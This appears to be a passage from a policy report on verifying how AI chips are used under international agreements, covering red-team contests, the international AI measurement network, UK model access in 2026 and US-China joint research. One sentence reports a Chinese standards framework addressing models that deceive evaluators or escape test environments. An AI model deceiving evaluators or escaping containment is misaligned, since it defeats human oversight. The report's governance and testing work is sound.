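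This separation is useful because people who build a device tend to test it against the problems they thought of while building it, and they have money and reputation at stake in the result. Agreeing in advance to publish the results also removes the temptation to drop an embarrassing test. The report can cover whether an attack succeeded, how long it took and what the repair cost, and leave out the method until the repair is finished.

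The testing is still not fully independent. Lucid Computing chose the first three claims, though it has asked companies, governments and researchers to challenge them. The institute that controls the attacks also runs the servers. This is partly realistic, because the likely cheat under a treaty would be an operator with full access to its own machines. But an operator that is using its cluster for other work may avoid attacks that could damage it. A second red team with no connection to the host could try those attacks on spare machines.

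The project still addresses a neglected problem. According to Lucid, Amodo's own review of the field found that nobody had started red-teaming recomputation, and that work on securing the re-run servers and inspecting network taps was behind schedule. Lucid acknowledges that its first system will fall well short of what a treaty would require. Sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster, and nobody has worked out how to install and check devices on 100,000 chips.

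### A contest with prizes for cheating

The Institute for Progress wants AIVEC, its proposed consortium, to give several teams real hardware and pay them to deceive one another. Its proposed "grand challenge" would run as follows:

1. AIVEC asks companies and governments which agreements might be useful.
2. National AI institutes, companies and other groups submit designs for verification systems.
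3. Judges and outside experts look for weaknesses on paper and choose the best designs.
4. Each chosen team gets a budget and full control of a small cluster, drawing less than one megawatt of power, on which it has to do real AI work.
5. The teams make a series of mock agreements, such as a promise to run only inference or never to run a particular model.
6. A team wins a prize if it breaks an agreement without being caught, or if it proves that another team has done so.

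Teams could install their tools on their own clusters, and on each other's if both sides agreed. That would give them practice in negotiating access as well as in engineering.

One megawatt is a generous limit. A server with eight H100 chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so a megawatt could support about 80 servers with some power left for cooling. At $300,000 each, 80 servers would cost $24 million. Equipping six teams this way would cost $144 million, while giving each team two servers would cost only $3.6 million. The contest could start with two servers per team and give more hardware to the teams that did well.

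The paper review in the third step would catch some problems that the contest could not. For example, a cheat might blackmail an employee or use chips sabotaged in the factory, and contest organisers could not reasonably let a team try either.

The rules would need a penalty for false accusations. Suppose the organisers check 20 periods of work, and a team cheats in four of them. A tool that flags all four has a perfect detection rate. If it also flags four of the 16 honest periods, half its accusations are wrong. Two real governments might abandon an agreement over false accusations like these. The organisers should secretly tell some teams to comply in each round, so that nobody can win by accusing everyone.

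A team that cheated successfully might also hide its method so that it could use it again in the next round. The organisers could pay the prize only after the team had explained the method to them in confidence, and then give the losing side time to repair its system.

The Institute wants CAISI to head the prize competitions but also names it as a possible contestant, so an independent panel should judge any contest that CAISI enters. The Institute expects no contest to produce attacks as strong as a major power's, and it would still want intelligence services to test anything meant for a treaty.

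### Building a verifiable data centre

Tools that pass separate tests may work badly together. If three tools each reduced a data centre's output by 4%, their combined effect would be a loss of nearly 12%, which a company willing to accept 4% might refuse. One tool could also interfere with another's evidence. For example, a gateway that changes the timing of network traffic could make power readings harder to interpret.

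The Institute for Progress wants AIVEC to coordinate a pilot data centre in which every part is verifiable. AIVEC's members would agree on a complete design that others could copy, then show that it could run frontier models at a reasonable cost. The Institute expects this to take a series of pilots and does not estimate the project's cost.

Checking which model is running would be a sensible first job. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as feasible with current methods and useful to businesses. It would reassure customers and help a developer detect an employee who had tampered with the model. Paying customers would cover some of the running costs.

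A data centre that served only those customers would provide almost no evidence on the harder claims, such as whether inspectors could find secret training, because its operators would have little reason to run training jobs and even less reason to hide them. AIVEC should reserve part of the building for mock violations and tell customers in advance that their work will share a site with the tests. It should also publish the slowdown and the number of false alarms, because companies will want both figures before they agree to install anything.

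### How to tell whether the lead institution is succeeding

A minister who is not an engineer needs milestones that are easy to check. The dates below assume that work starts in January 2027 and that the government wants a device in use by the end of 2028.

| By the end of | What should exist |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | A public list of target claims and a signed agreement with an outside red team |
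| June 2027 | Hardware that outside teams can use and alter, and a first round of grants |
| December 2027 | A prototype that checks one claim on real AI chips, and published results from the first attacks |
| March 2028 | The red team's full assessment, and a decision on whether to manufacture the device |
| December 2028 | The device at work in at least one data centre, with published figures for cost, slowdown and false alarms |

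The agreement with the red team comes first because contracts and security clearances can take months. If the institution waits until it has a prototype, it will be tempted to let the builders run the early tests, and ministers may then have only the builders' results when they have to decide about manufacture.

The sign of failure that is easiest to overlook is an institution producing reports but no prototypes, because a new institution can look busy by holding workshops and publishing plans. A technical plan is useful in the first few months, but by the end of 2027 a minister should be able to visit a laboratory and watch a device check a real workload.

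A run of perfect results should also cause concern. If 20 independent attacks all fail, similar attacks could still succeed up to 14% of the time, at the 95% confidence level. The result is even weaker evidence if the builders chose the attacks. The minister should ask who wrote the test plan, whether the builders saw it in advance and when the institution last published a failure. Changes to a target claim after a bad test should raise the same concern, unless diplomats asked for them.

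A prototype that the red team defeats is useful if the engineers learn whether they can repair it. If they can't, the institution should close the project and move the money to another method of verifying the same claim. If the lead institution has no prototype by December 2027, or hasn't let any outsider attack the one it has, it should lose control of the next year's grants until it fixes the problem.

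## Coordinating with counterpart institutes through an international network

A lead institution's own tests can convince its ministers that a verification device works, but foreign governments will want their own engineers to test it too. AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union already run joint tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), though so far they have tested only AI models.

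### From Seoul to San Diego

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their work on AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) suggests that they might exchange tests, set up shared technical resources and encourage good research security. It doesn't commit them to any of this, and CSIS pointed out before the first meeting that it defined no specific goals or mechanisms. Germany and Italy signed, but they were not on the list of members that the US government confirmed in September, which did include Kenya.

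In July 2026 the network still had its original ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. NIST's *FACT SHEET* on the launch lists four priorities: safety research, good practice in testing models, common ways of interpreting the results, and wider information sharing.

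The network announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. Members wrote a joint research agenda, and governments and foundations then paid for their own projects rather than contributing to a common fund, including $3.8 million from the United States and $1.8 million a year from South Korea. Verification research could use the same arrangement, so members would not have to negotiate who pays for what.

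In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and removed "safety" from the Network's name, six months after the United States had removed it from the name of its own institute. Britain became the Network's coordinator. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as reflecting a stronger focus on the science of measuring and evaluating AI.

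### Three joint tests and a guide

The first joint test is the most useful one for anyone planning to test verification tools. In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same school maths problems to the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the model scored 96.4% in the American test, 94.8% in the British and 89.9% in the Singaporean. When the teams compared their code, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

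Scores on a reading test differed for another reason. No team made a mistake, but the American team spent extra time improving its instructions to the model. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's test, compared with 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second test, which looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third test covered AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain led the work on cyberattacks and Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran the main tests in its part of the work, and other members translated the tasks and judged the results in their own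 languages. Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud.

That division of labour partly makes up for the members' unequal budgets, since an institute with few engineers can still supply something the others lack. It would help less with hardware work, because a member without a server has fewer ways to contribute.

The United States helped lead the first test but is not listed as a participant in the second or third. It has not left the Network. The Australian Government records that American representatives attended a meeting in July 2025, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a later list of agreed practices. But membership is voluntary, and a member can attend meetings without contributing to the work.

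### Is compute verification part of its job?

The Seoul statement, the four priorities and the Network's published guidance don't mention checking how anyone uses AI chips. The first guide from the Network (NAAIMES), *Best Practice* (2026), covers automatically graded tests of models. It leaves out six other kinds of evaluation that the Network may cover later, all of which concern models or what people do with them, including tests of agents and studies of how much a model helps its users.

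After the network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 to complete the guide, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) said that they planned to give agents particular attention in their next guidance.

However, the founding statement is broad enough to allow verification. A shared set of power recordings would be a "shared technical resource", and a common test for network taps would serve the statement's aim of making members' methods compatible. "Measurement" in the Network's name could also cover measuring what a chip does, although members have used it to mean measuring what models can do. Members could take up verification without rewriting the statement, but a reluctant member could probably delay the decision to do so.

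The Institute for Progress recommends that the Network work with institutes outside it, such as China's, to harmonise verification techniques and guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. It argues that national institutes have the technical expertise, so they should agree on good practice first and then take it to larger international groups.

China is the hardest outsider to include, and Germany would be an easier start. Germany now has an AI Safety and Security Institute, signed the Seoul statement, and already works with Britain. Inviting outsiders would not be new, since scientists from non-member governments attended the San Francisco meeting.

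The Institute's sequence could be slow. The Network took 20 months from its first meeting to publish a guide on automated model tests, which its members already knew how to run. At that pace, a verification guide begun in January 2027 would appear in September 2028. If the members started the guide only after San Diego, it took them about seven months, and the same pace would produce a verification guide in August 2027. But verification is a harder subject. Cankaya published his system design partly to find out where researchers disagree about objectives and threats, and institutes can't harmonise methods until they know what the methods are for.

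### Starting a working group

A lead institution should first name one person whom foreign institutes can contact directly, because engineers will stop sending messages if each one has to go through a foreign ministry. That person needs enough engineering knowledge to discuss a failed test and enough authority to share the results.

The contact could then propose a working group to Britain, which coordinates the Network. Not every member would have to join. Two or three members led each of the Network's joint tests, and Australia and Canada led its research agenda on AI-generated content, so there is precedent for starting with the members that are willing. Three or four institutes with some access to hardware would be enough to begin.

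The group's first product could be a single page listing two or three claims that its governments would like to verify. Amodo has asked governments for exactly this kind of guidance. Next would come a test protocol for each claim. Suppose the claim is that a server did only inference yesterday. Before any institute tests a tool, the group should agree on:

- what counts as training, for example any change to a model's weights
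- which chip and software versions to use
- how long the attackers have, and what they know about the tool
- how soon an alarm must sound to count as a detection
- how many false alarms are acceptable
- when each institute will publish, including when the tool fails.

The reading test in 2024 shows why the list should include how much time the attackers have. If one country's red team has two days and another's has two months, the same device will look much safer in the first country.

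Timing rules can matter just as much. Suppose a monitor watches 40 hidden training jobs and raises an alarm within a minute for 30 of them and within an hour for 38. From the same recordings, an institute that sets a one-minute limit would report a detection rate of 75%, and one that allows an hour would report 95%. A disagreement of a few points on a maths test means some debugging for the teams, but under a treaty a similar disagreement could lead one government to accuse another of cheating. The three teams in 2024 discussed registering their plans before a test and agreeing how to report negative results, and a verification group should require both.

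The members' institutes mostly test models, so they are better prepared to work on the protocols than on the devices. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists principles that the members already share, such as stating a test's purpose in advance, making it repeatable and reporting the uncertainty. These principles also apply to testing hardware such as power meters. For work on the devices, each institute could bring in a hardware specialist from a university or a national laboratory.

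### Deciding who sees the results

Members have not settled how much evaluators should disclose. After San Diego, they listed it as an open question. In 2026, Canada's institute published a paper arguing for as much transparency as possible, with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain a test's purpose and method but withhold details that could help someone cause harm, such as data on biological weapons or successful ways around a model's safeguards.

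A verification group could sort its results into three levels:

| Level | What belongs there | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Target claims, protocols, device designs, error rates, and flaws that engineers have repaired | Everyone |
| Members only | Unrepaired flaws, draft results, and recordings from companies' machines | Named staff in the working group |
| Classified | Intelligence agencies' methods of attack, and evidence about hidden data centres | Governments with a suitable security agreement |

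Most results should be public. A government will not install a device in its data centres without knowing how it works, so any tool meant for a treaty must remain secure when its design is public. Secrecy also matters less now than it will later, because no treaty depends on today's prototypes. Publishing a flaw in one does little damage and may attract someone who can fix it. Flaws in chips that data centres already use are an exception, because criminals could exploit them at once.

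The middle level creates a problem because the United States is already a member and would be one of the main countries whose chips inspectors checked. If the group shares unrepaired flaws among members, American officials will learn how to defeat tools meant to check American companies, and Chinese officials will not. Beijing could reasonably object to adopting a tool with that history. The group could reduce this problem by publishing every flaw after a repair or after 90 days, whichever came first, unless the flaw also affected equipment already in commercial use.

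The Network is the wrong place for the classified level because only four of its ten members belong to the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. Those governments would have to share sensitive reports directly, and the other six members would have to accept that they could not see some of the evidence. The Network should therefore avoid basing its public conclusions on classified tests. A claim that a device withstood a secret attack would persuade very few people outside the Five Eyes.

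### Lending staff and running a first exercise

Staff exchanges are a cheap way to spread skills, but there are very few verification engineers. If each of the ten members borrowed one of the 15 full-time engineers Milton counted, two-thirds of the field would be on secondment. It would be better for members to send their own staff to the engineers. A model tester from Japan or Canada could spend three months with a team that already has a testbed and go home able to run the next test.

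The first joint exercise should need little equipment. One member would record the power use of a server during 40 short jobs, some of them training disguised as inference, and send copies to the others. Each recipient would decide which jobs were training before seeing the answers. At ten million two-byte readings a second, a five-second recording takes up about 100 megabytes, so all 40 would fit on a four-gigabyte memory stick. The seismologists of the Geneva group started in much the same way in 1984, by exchanging brief descriptions of signals.

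The group should compare the institutes' verdicts as well as their scores. Two institutes could each be right about 36 of the 40 jobs (90%) but disagree about eight (20%) if they were wrong about different jobs. Seah and colleagues used a similar measure, the discrepancy rate, for how often a human and an AI judge disagreed about an agent's behaviour. A high rate among institutes would be a warning that two honest inspectorates could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

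In a second round, each institute could recompute the same answers from an open model on its own chips and check whether the results match. This would test whether exact recomputation, which Cankaya achieved on machines he controlled, also works for teams in different countries with different working practices. It would also show which members have usable hardware.

In its 2026 paper on limited resources, France's institute recommends that evaluators first ask which decision a test will inform and what result would change the next step, and then begin with a lightweight test. If the recordings gave poor results, a group would know to improve the method before anyone bought a rack of chips. The 2024 pilot took about two months, with weekly meetings, so a group that formed in early 2027 could plausibly have results by summer.

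### Britain's access to American models in 2026

American companies own much of what AISI tests and give the institute early access under voluntary agreements. That access became uncertain in September 2026, and the public record of what happened consists of official statements and anonymous briefings.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a limited set of approved partners. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not been able to test it beforehand. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of its pre-release tests, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. In June, the US government had already temporarily barred foreign users from two other Anthropic models.

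AISI confirmed on the record that it had no access to Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a letter of 7 September, the committee complained that its request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months (Business and Trade Committee, 2026).

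Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* identifies the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, and traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an unnamed senior American official, who gave the reason as "Because they're American companies".

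A British official, also speaking anonymously, confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment, and neither Anthropic nor the White House replied immediately. The British government said publicly only that AISI continued to work closely with the US government and the companies.

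The American official described the review as existing policy for every new frontier model, but only weeks earlier AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. American testers may have finished with Astra first, or the policy may have been newer than the official suggested. Some coverage also treats the White House request as the reason AISI did not get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was that the model was available only to a set of American organisations, which is consistent with a government request but does not confirm one.

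In October The Telegraph reported that the White House had changed course after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeated the report shortly before Narayan gave his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) at Imperial College London on 12 October. He said ministers had worked with the US government and the companies "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release (quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*), and confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

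The Indian Express notes that Narayan did not name every model and that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access, which may be why he spoke of retaining access. His one example was Gemini, which is made by Google. The reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the example did not show that those two companies had resumed sharing. Bloomberg nevertheless described the outcome as a reversal of American policy, in NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that testing would continue.

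Verification research is less exposed to this kind of dispute than model testing. A laboratory running an open model on its own chips does not need the White House's permission, and the Network used an open model for its first joint test. But the research will eventually need realistic workloads from American developers and technical help from Nvidia, and the US government could delay either. A lead institution outside the United States should get written commitments for both, with a notice period before anyone withdraws. It should also keep copies of shared recordings in at least two countries.

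The American demand to look first could easily extend to verification results. If a joint exercise found a serious flaw in an Nvidia chip, US officials would have good reason to want it repaired before ten governments knew about it. The working group could give the manufacturer's government a fixed period of advance notice, perhaps 30 days, under a rule that applies equally to every member. Without such a rule, members would have to negotiate disclosure each time they found a flaw.

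### Agreements between two countries

Britain signed or renewed several agreements with individual partners in 2026. None of the published descriptions mentions compute verification, but each contains something a verification programme could use.

| Partner | What the two sides agreed | Use for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, May | Joint research, including ways to measure and test risks, with the possibility of staff exchanges | Training staff at a new institute |
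| Canada, October | Common security standards, coordinated tests, and Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports | Sharing serious flaws and attack methods |
| Germany | Aligned research priorities and exchanges of expertise | Bringing in an institute outside the Network |

The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) noted in May that Australia's institute was still being set up, so Britain would probably do most of the teaching at first. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* mentions staff exchanges as another possibility. Because the Australian institute is still hiring, it could also recruit a hardware engineer before its working practices are settled.

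Canada offers more, because its agreement, published by The St Kitts Nevis Observer, provides for regular exchanges on testing methods as well as the confidential channel. Narayan told Parliament in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that the two countries also cooperate on supercomputing. In December 2025 they agreed a partnership involving Britain's National Supercomputing Centre. Two countries that already share large computers could add power meters to them more easily than ten members could agree on a site for a new testbed.

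EU law limits Germany's agreement with the UK. The German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security* calls the cooperation "open by design" but says that it reflects the powers EU law gives to the EU AI Office. Germany could join a research exercise without much difficulty, but the EU would have to be involved if the exercise turned into a rule for companies.

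Bilateral agreements are quicker than working through the Network and better suited to sharing secrets. But linking all ten members in pairs would take 45 agreements, and a protocol negotiated 45 times would come out differently each time. Two institutes could sensibly use a bilateral agreement to test a method together, then give the working group whatever works.

Such agreements also do not guarantee access. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to share information and exchange experts, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. They added a technology deal in 2025, promising to cooperate on measurement and evaluations in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America*. The dispute over AISI's access came a year later. The 2025 deal may still be useful because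 it covers joint research with the US Energy Department, whose laboratories are among the stronger candidates for an American lead institution.

### A coalition of middle powers

Some governments would like an arrangement that depends less on the United States. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, said the country would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this should not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, where five companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

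In September a Canadian minister gathered like-minded counterparts to discuss AI safety, and three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models at the United Nations.

One objection is that these countries have little to bargain with. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a private meeting in Ottawa in June, where one policy adviser said that nothing would happen if Carney called for a pause, because Canada lacks the right chips. The adviser saw this as a reason to build a coalition. Another speaker said that worried employees of American AI companies wanted middle powers to step in because they doubted their own government's good faith. Nobody at the meeting can be identified, so it is hard to know how widely those employees' views are shared.

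The lack of chips matters much less for research than for a pause. A team can test a network tap on two servers, which a middle power can afford. These countries could begin without waiting for either superpower, as Sweden did with its seismologists. But the coalition could not supply a frontier developer's real workloads, and its members would eventually have to persuade both Washington and Beijing to use what they built.

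The coalition could also draw staff away from the Network. Britain, Canada and France belong to both, and their institutes do not have enough hardware engineers for two sets of meetings. The simplest solution would be for the coalition to fund experiments and for the Network's working group, with Germany as a guest, to set the protocols.

### The UN, the G20 and the Geneva summit

Larger forums are poorly suited to designing a power meter, but they can give the work political backing and bring in countries that have no institute.

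| Forum | What it could contribute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | A hearing for countries that develop no frontier AI | Agreement among so many governments is slow |
| G20 | Attention from leaders, including those of the United States and China | The US president opposes global rules on AI |
| 2027 AI summit in Geneva | A deadline and an audience for a demonstration | A single meeting cannot manage a programme |

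The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests that a working verification system could make it easier to share AI technology around the world, presumably because a supplier that can check how its chips are used has less reason to refuse to sell them. That would give poorer countries a reason to care about verification, and make it attractive to governments that don't want to slow AI down.

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that AI will be the main focus. He wants a single set of global principles and standards, but Donald Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme" the same week. Britain might do better to ask G20 governments only to let their engineers join a technical exercise. Joining would not commit any government to a rule, so the United States could take part while still rejecting global regulation.

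Other proposals would create a new institution. In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). Containment is a different task from checking how a rival uses its chips, but such a body might later take on verification. It could have the permanent staff that the Network lacks, but governments would first have to agree to found it, and waiting for that agreement could delay research by years.

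The Geneva summit, where Milton wants ministers to raise verification, is more useful as a deadline for a technical demonstration, since speeches in favour of verification would add little to those of 2026. A working group could bring a server, let visiting officials choose whether it trains a model or only runs one, and have three institutes try to tell which from the power readings alone. Even if some of the answers were wrong, officials would learn more about the state of the technology than they would from a communiqué, and the institutes would have to agree on a protocol beforehand.

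## Doing verification research with China

Most of the 2026 proposals are meant for an agreement between the United States and China, but China is not a member of the Network. A lead institution therefore needs a way to work with Chinese engineers whom its own government may treat as rivals.

### Why a tool from one side may be useless

If American engineers spent two years developing a power meter and then offered it to China as part of a deal, Chinese officials would worry that it collected more data than it should, much as each side worries about the other's chips. Chinese engineers could take the meter apart, but they would have had no say in what it measures or how it distinguishes a violation from a fault.

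In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026), an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes why China and the United States each object to the other's approach. Dong writes that China cannot separate an evaluation system based on closed American models from the interests of the companies that make them, and that Washington is not much reassured by a safety pledge that outsiders cannot check. Dong concludes that verification must be continuous, independent and jointly designed. The article is mostly about testing models, but China's objection applies at least as strongly to an American device inside a Chinese data centre.

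Dong also complains that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy and give export controls "a respectable name". This complaint is awkward for CAISI because it is part of the Commerce Department, which enforces those controls.

The need for tools that work on Chinese chips is also growing. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 20 November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because China was trying to develop its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If he is right, more Chinese AI work will run on chips that Western verification teams have hardly measured. A monitor like Kimpson's would need new recordings from those chips, and someone in China would have to make them.

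### What joint research could give away

Engineers can interpret power readings better if they know how a chip manages its power and memory, but manufacturers keep some of that information confidential. Readings from a real training run could also reveal how efficiently a developer uses its chips.

Security testing carries a larger risk. A method of faking a chip's signed reports might also help a spy steal model weights from an American data centre, and it would keep working until the manufacturer fixed the flaw. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that work on verification could guide people trying to evade it. Intelligence agencies risk even more, since the attacks they choose reveal their capabilities. Discussing how to find hidden data centres could also reveal what their satellites can detect.

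*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) suggests a test for deciding what to share. If a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even an adversary to adopt it. The same test works for verification if a lead institution applies it to one item at a time. Sharing an agreed format for power recordings would give a rival almost nothing it could use elsewhere, while revealing an unrepaired flaw in an Nvidia chip would give it a great deal.

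### Who would take part on the Chinese side

China has no single equivalent of AISI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, meaning that the agencies with power don't know how to test advanced models and the people who do know lack power. The last column below is a rough judgement of what each Chinese body could offer.

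| Body | Standing | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Regulates AI services offered to the public | Getting companies to cooperate |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees the electronics industry | Access to chip makers |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Led the Chinese side in talks in 2024 | Approving official contacts |
| TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee | Issues guidance on AI risks | Turning a test protocol into a Chinese standard |
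| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Technical network without regulatory power | Engineers, and a first contact for foreign institutes |
| Universities such as Tsinghua and Fudan | No authority over companies | Early, unofficial research |

*Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that many of China's best technical experts work in research institutes that cannot require companies to open their newest models or internal logs. The CAC and the national planning commission have more influence and have sent representatives to Chinese laboratories to discuss limiting the release of the most advanced models.

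Chinese regulators can already inspect training data and algorithms, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But those powers apply to companies that provide AI services to the public, so they may not cover models that a company trains and uses only internally. TC260's latest framework mentions models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. It calls on developers to check safety during training, but gives outside evaluators no legal right to watch.

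Asia Society considers the US institute, CAISI, indispensable to any serious discussion of testing. It also considers CAISI an awkward diplomatic counterpart, because CAISI's expertise ties it to assessments of Chinese models that are sometimes politicised. A British or Singaporean institute might find it easier to make the first approach to China.

Whoever makes the contact should start with engineers and ask a ministry to approve it in writing. The American and Chinese governments held an AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not continue under the next American president. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the dialogue without support from institutions with technical skill and authority.

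### What the two governments discussed in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed it the following week, according to the South China Morning Post (2026), but the US government made no matching announcement at the time. Fudan University (2026) judged that the meeting had helped move AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries.

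Around the start of September, the state broadcaster CCTV published what many observers took to be China's conditions for the next round. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes a translation. The first condition was to distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The second was for the United States to prove, with third-party audits, that any rules would bind its own companies. The post also raised the idea of jointly testing capabilities that could cause serious harm.

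On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the two governments warn each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen that issue. By the end of Xi's visit to Washington the following weekend, both governments had agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. VOA (2026) reported that the channel was still not working by mid-November.

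Bessent described the American agenda on 10 November, nine days before the leaders met again in Shenzhen. He expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The two sides described the outcome differently. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, mentions neither the agreement on military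 operations nor the guardrails. Its one sentence on AI says Xi called for closer communication to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

None of these public accounts mentions checking how either country uses its AI chips. Officials may have discussed it privately, but it does not appear to have been on the agenda. The closest official topic is model testing. CCTV also demanded audits of American companies, which is the nearest thing to a Chinese request for verification. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

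### A paper by American, Chinese and European authors

Researchers went further than the officials. Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), by twelve authors from the United States, China and Europe. The paper draws on past US-Chinese cooperation and examines how to turn general goals into concrete claims that can be checked. It also discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure.

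The approaches might be combined to check a claim that a data centre does only inference. Oversight could mean inspectors visiting the site and examining its records, proof could mean cryptographic evidence that a declared model produced a given answer, and infrastructure could mean power meters or network taps. A proof covers only that answer, so inspectors or meters would have to look for undeclared work on the same machines.

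Shih and colleagues say that these methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research, testing, and engagement with public authorities and industry. Dong says scientists from China, the United States, Europe and Singapore should decide together what evidence to require and how to check it without exposing model weights or trade secrets.

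A lead institution could turn these aims into four rules for a first project, alongside the publication rules suggested for the Network's working group:

- Engineers from both countries write the claim and the test plan.
- Each side can examine and take apart any device the other supplies.
- Each side has its own red team.
- Both receive the same raw data at the same time.

The paper is useful to a lead institution as a starting point for conversation because Chinese researchers helped to write it. It does not commit either government to anything.

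### The export rule of November 2026

A new American rule on access to AI chips came into force on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, says the rule should stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting computing power in other countries. It adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work (BIS, 2026). China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

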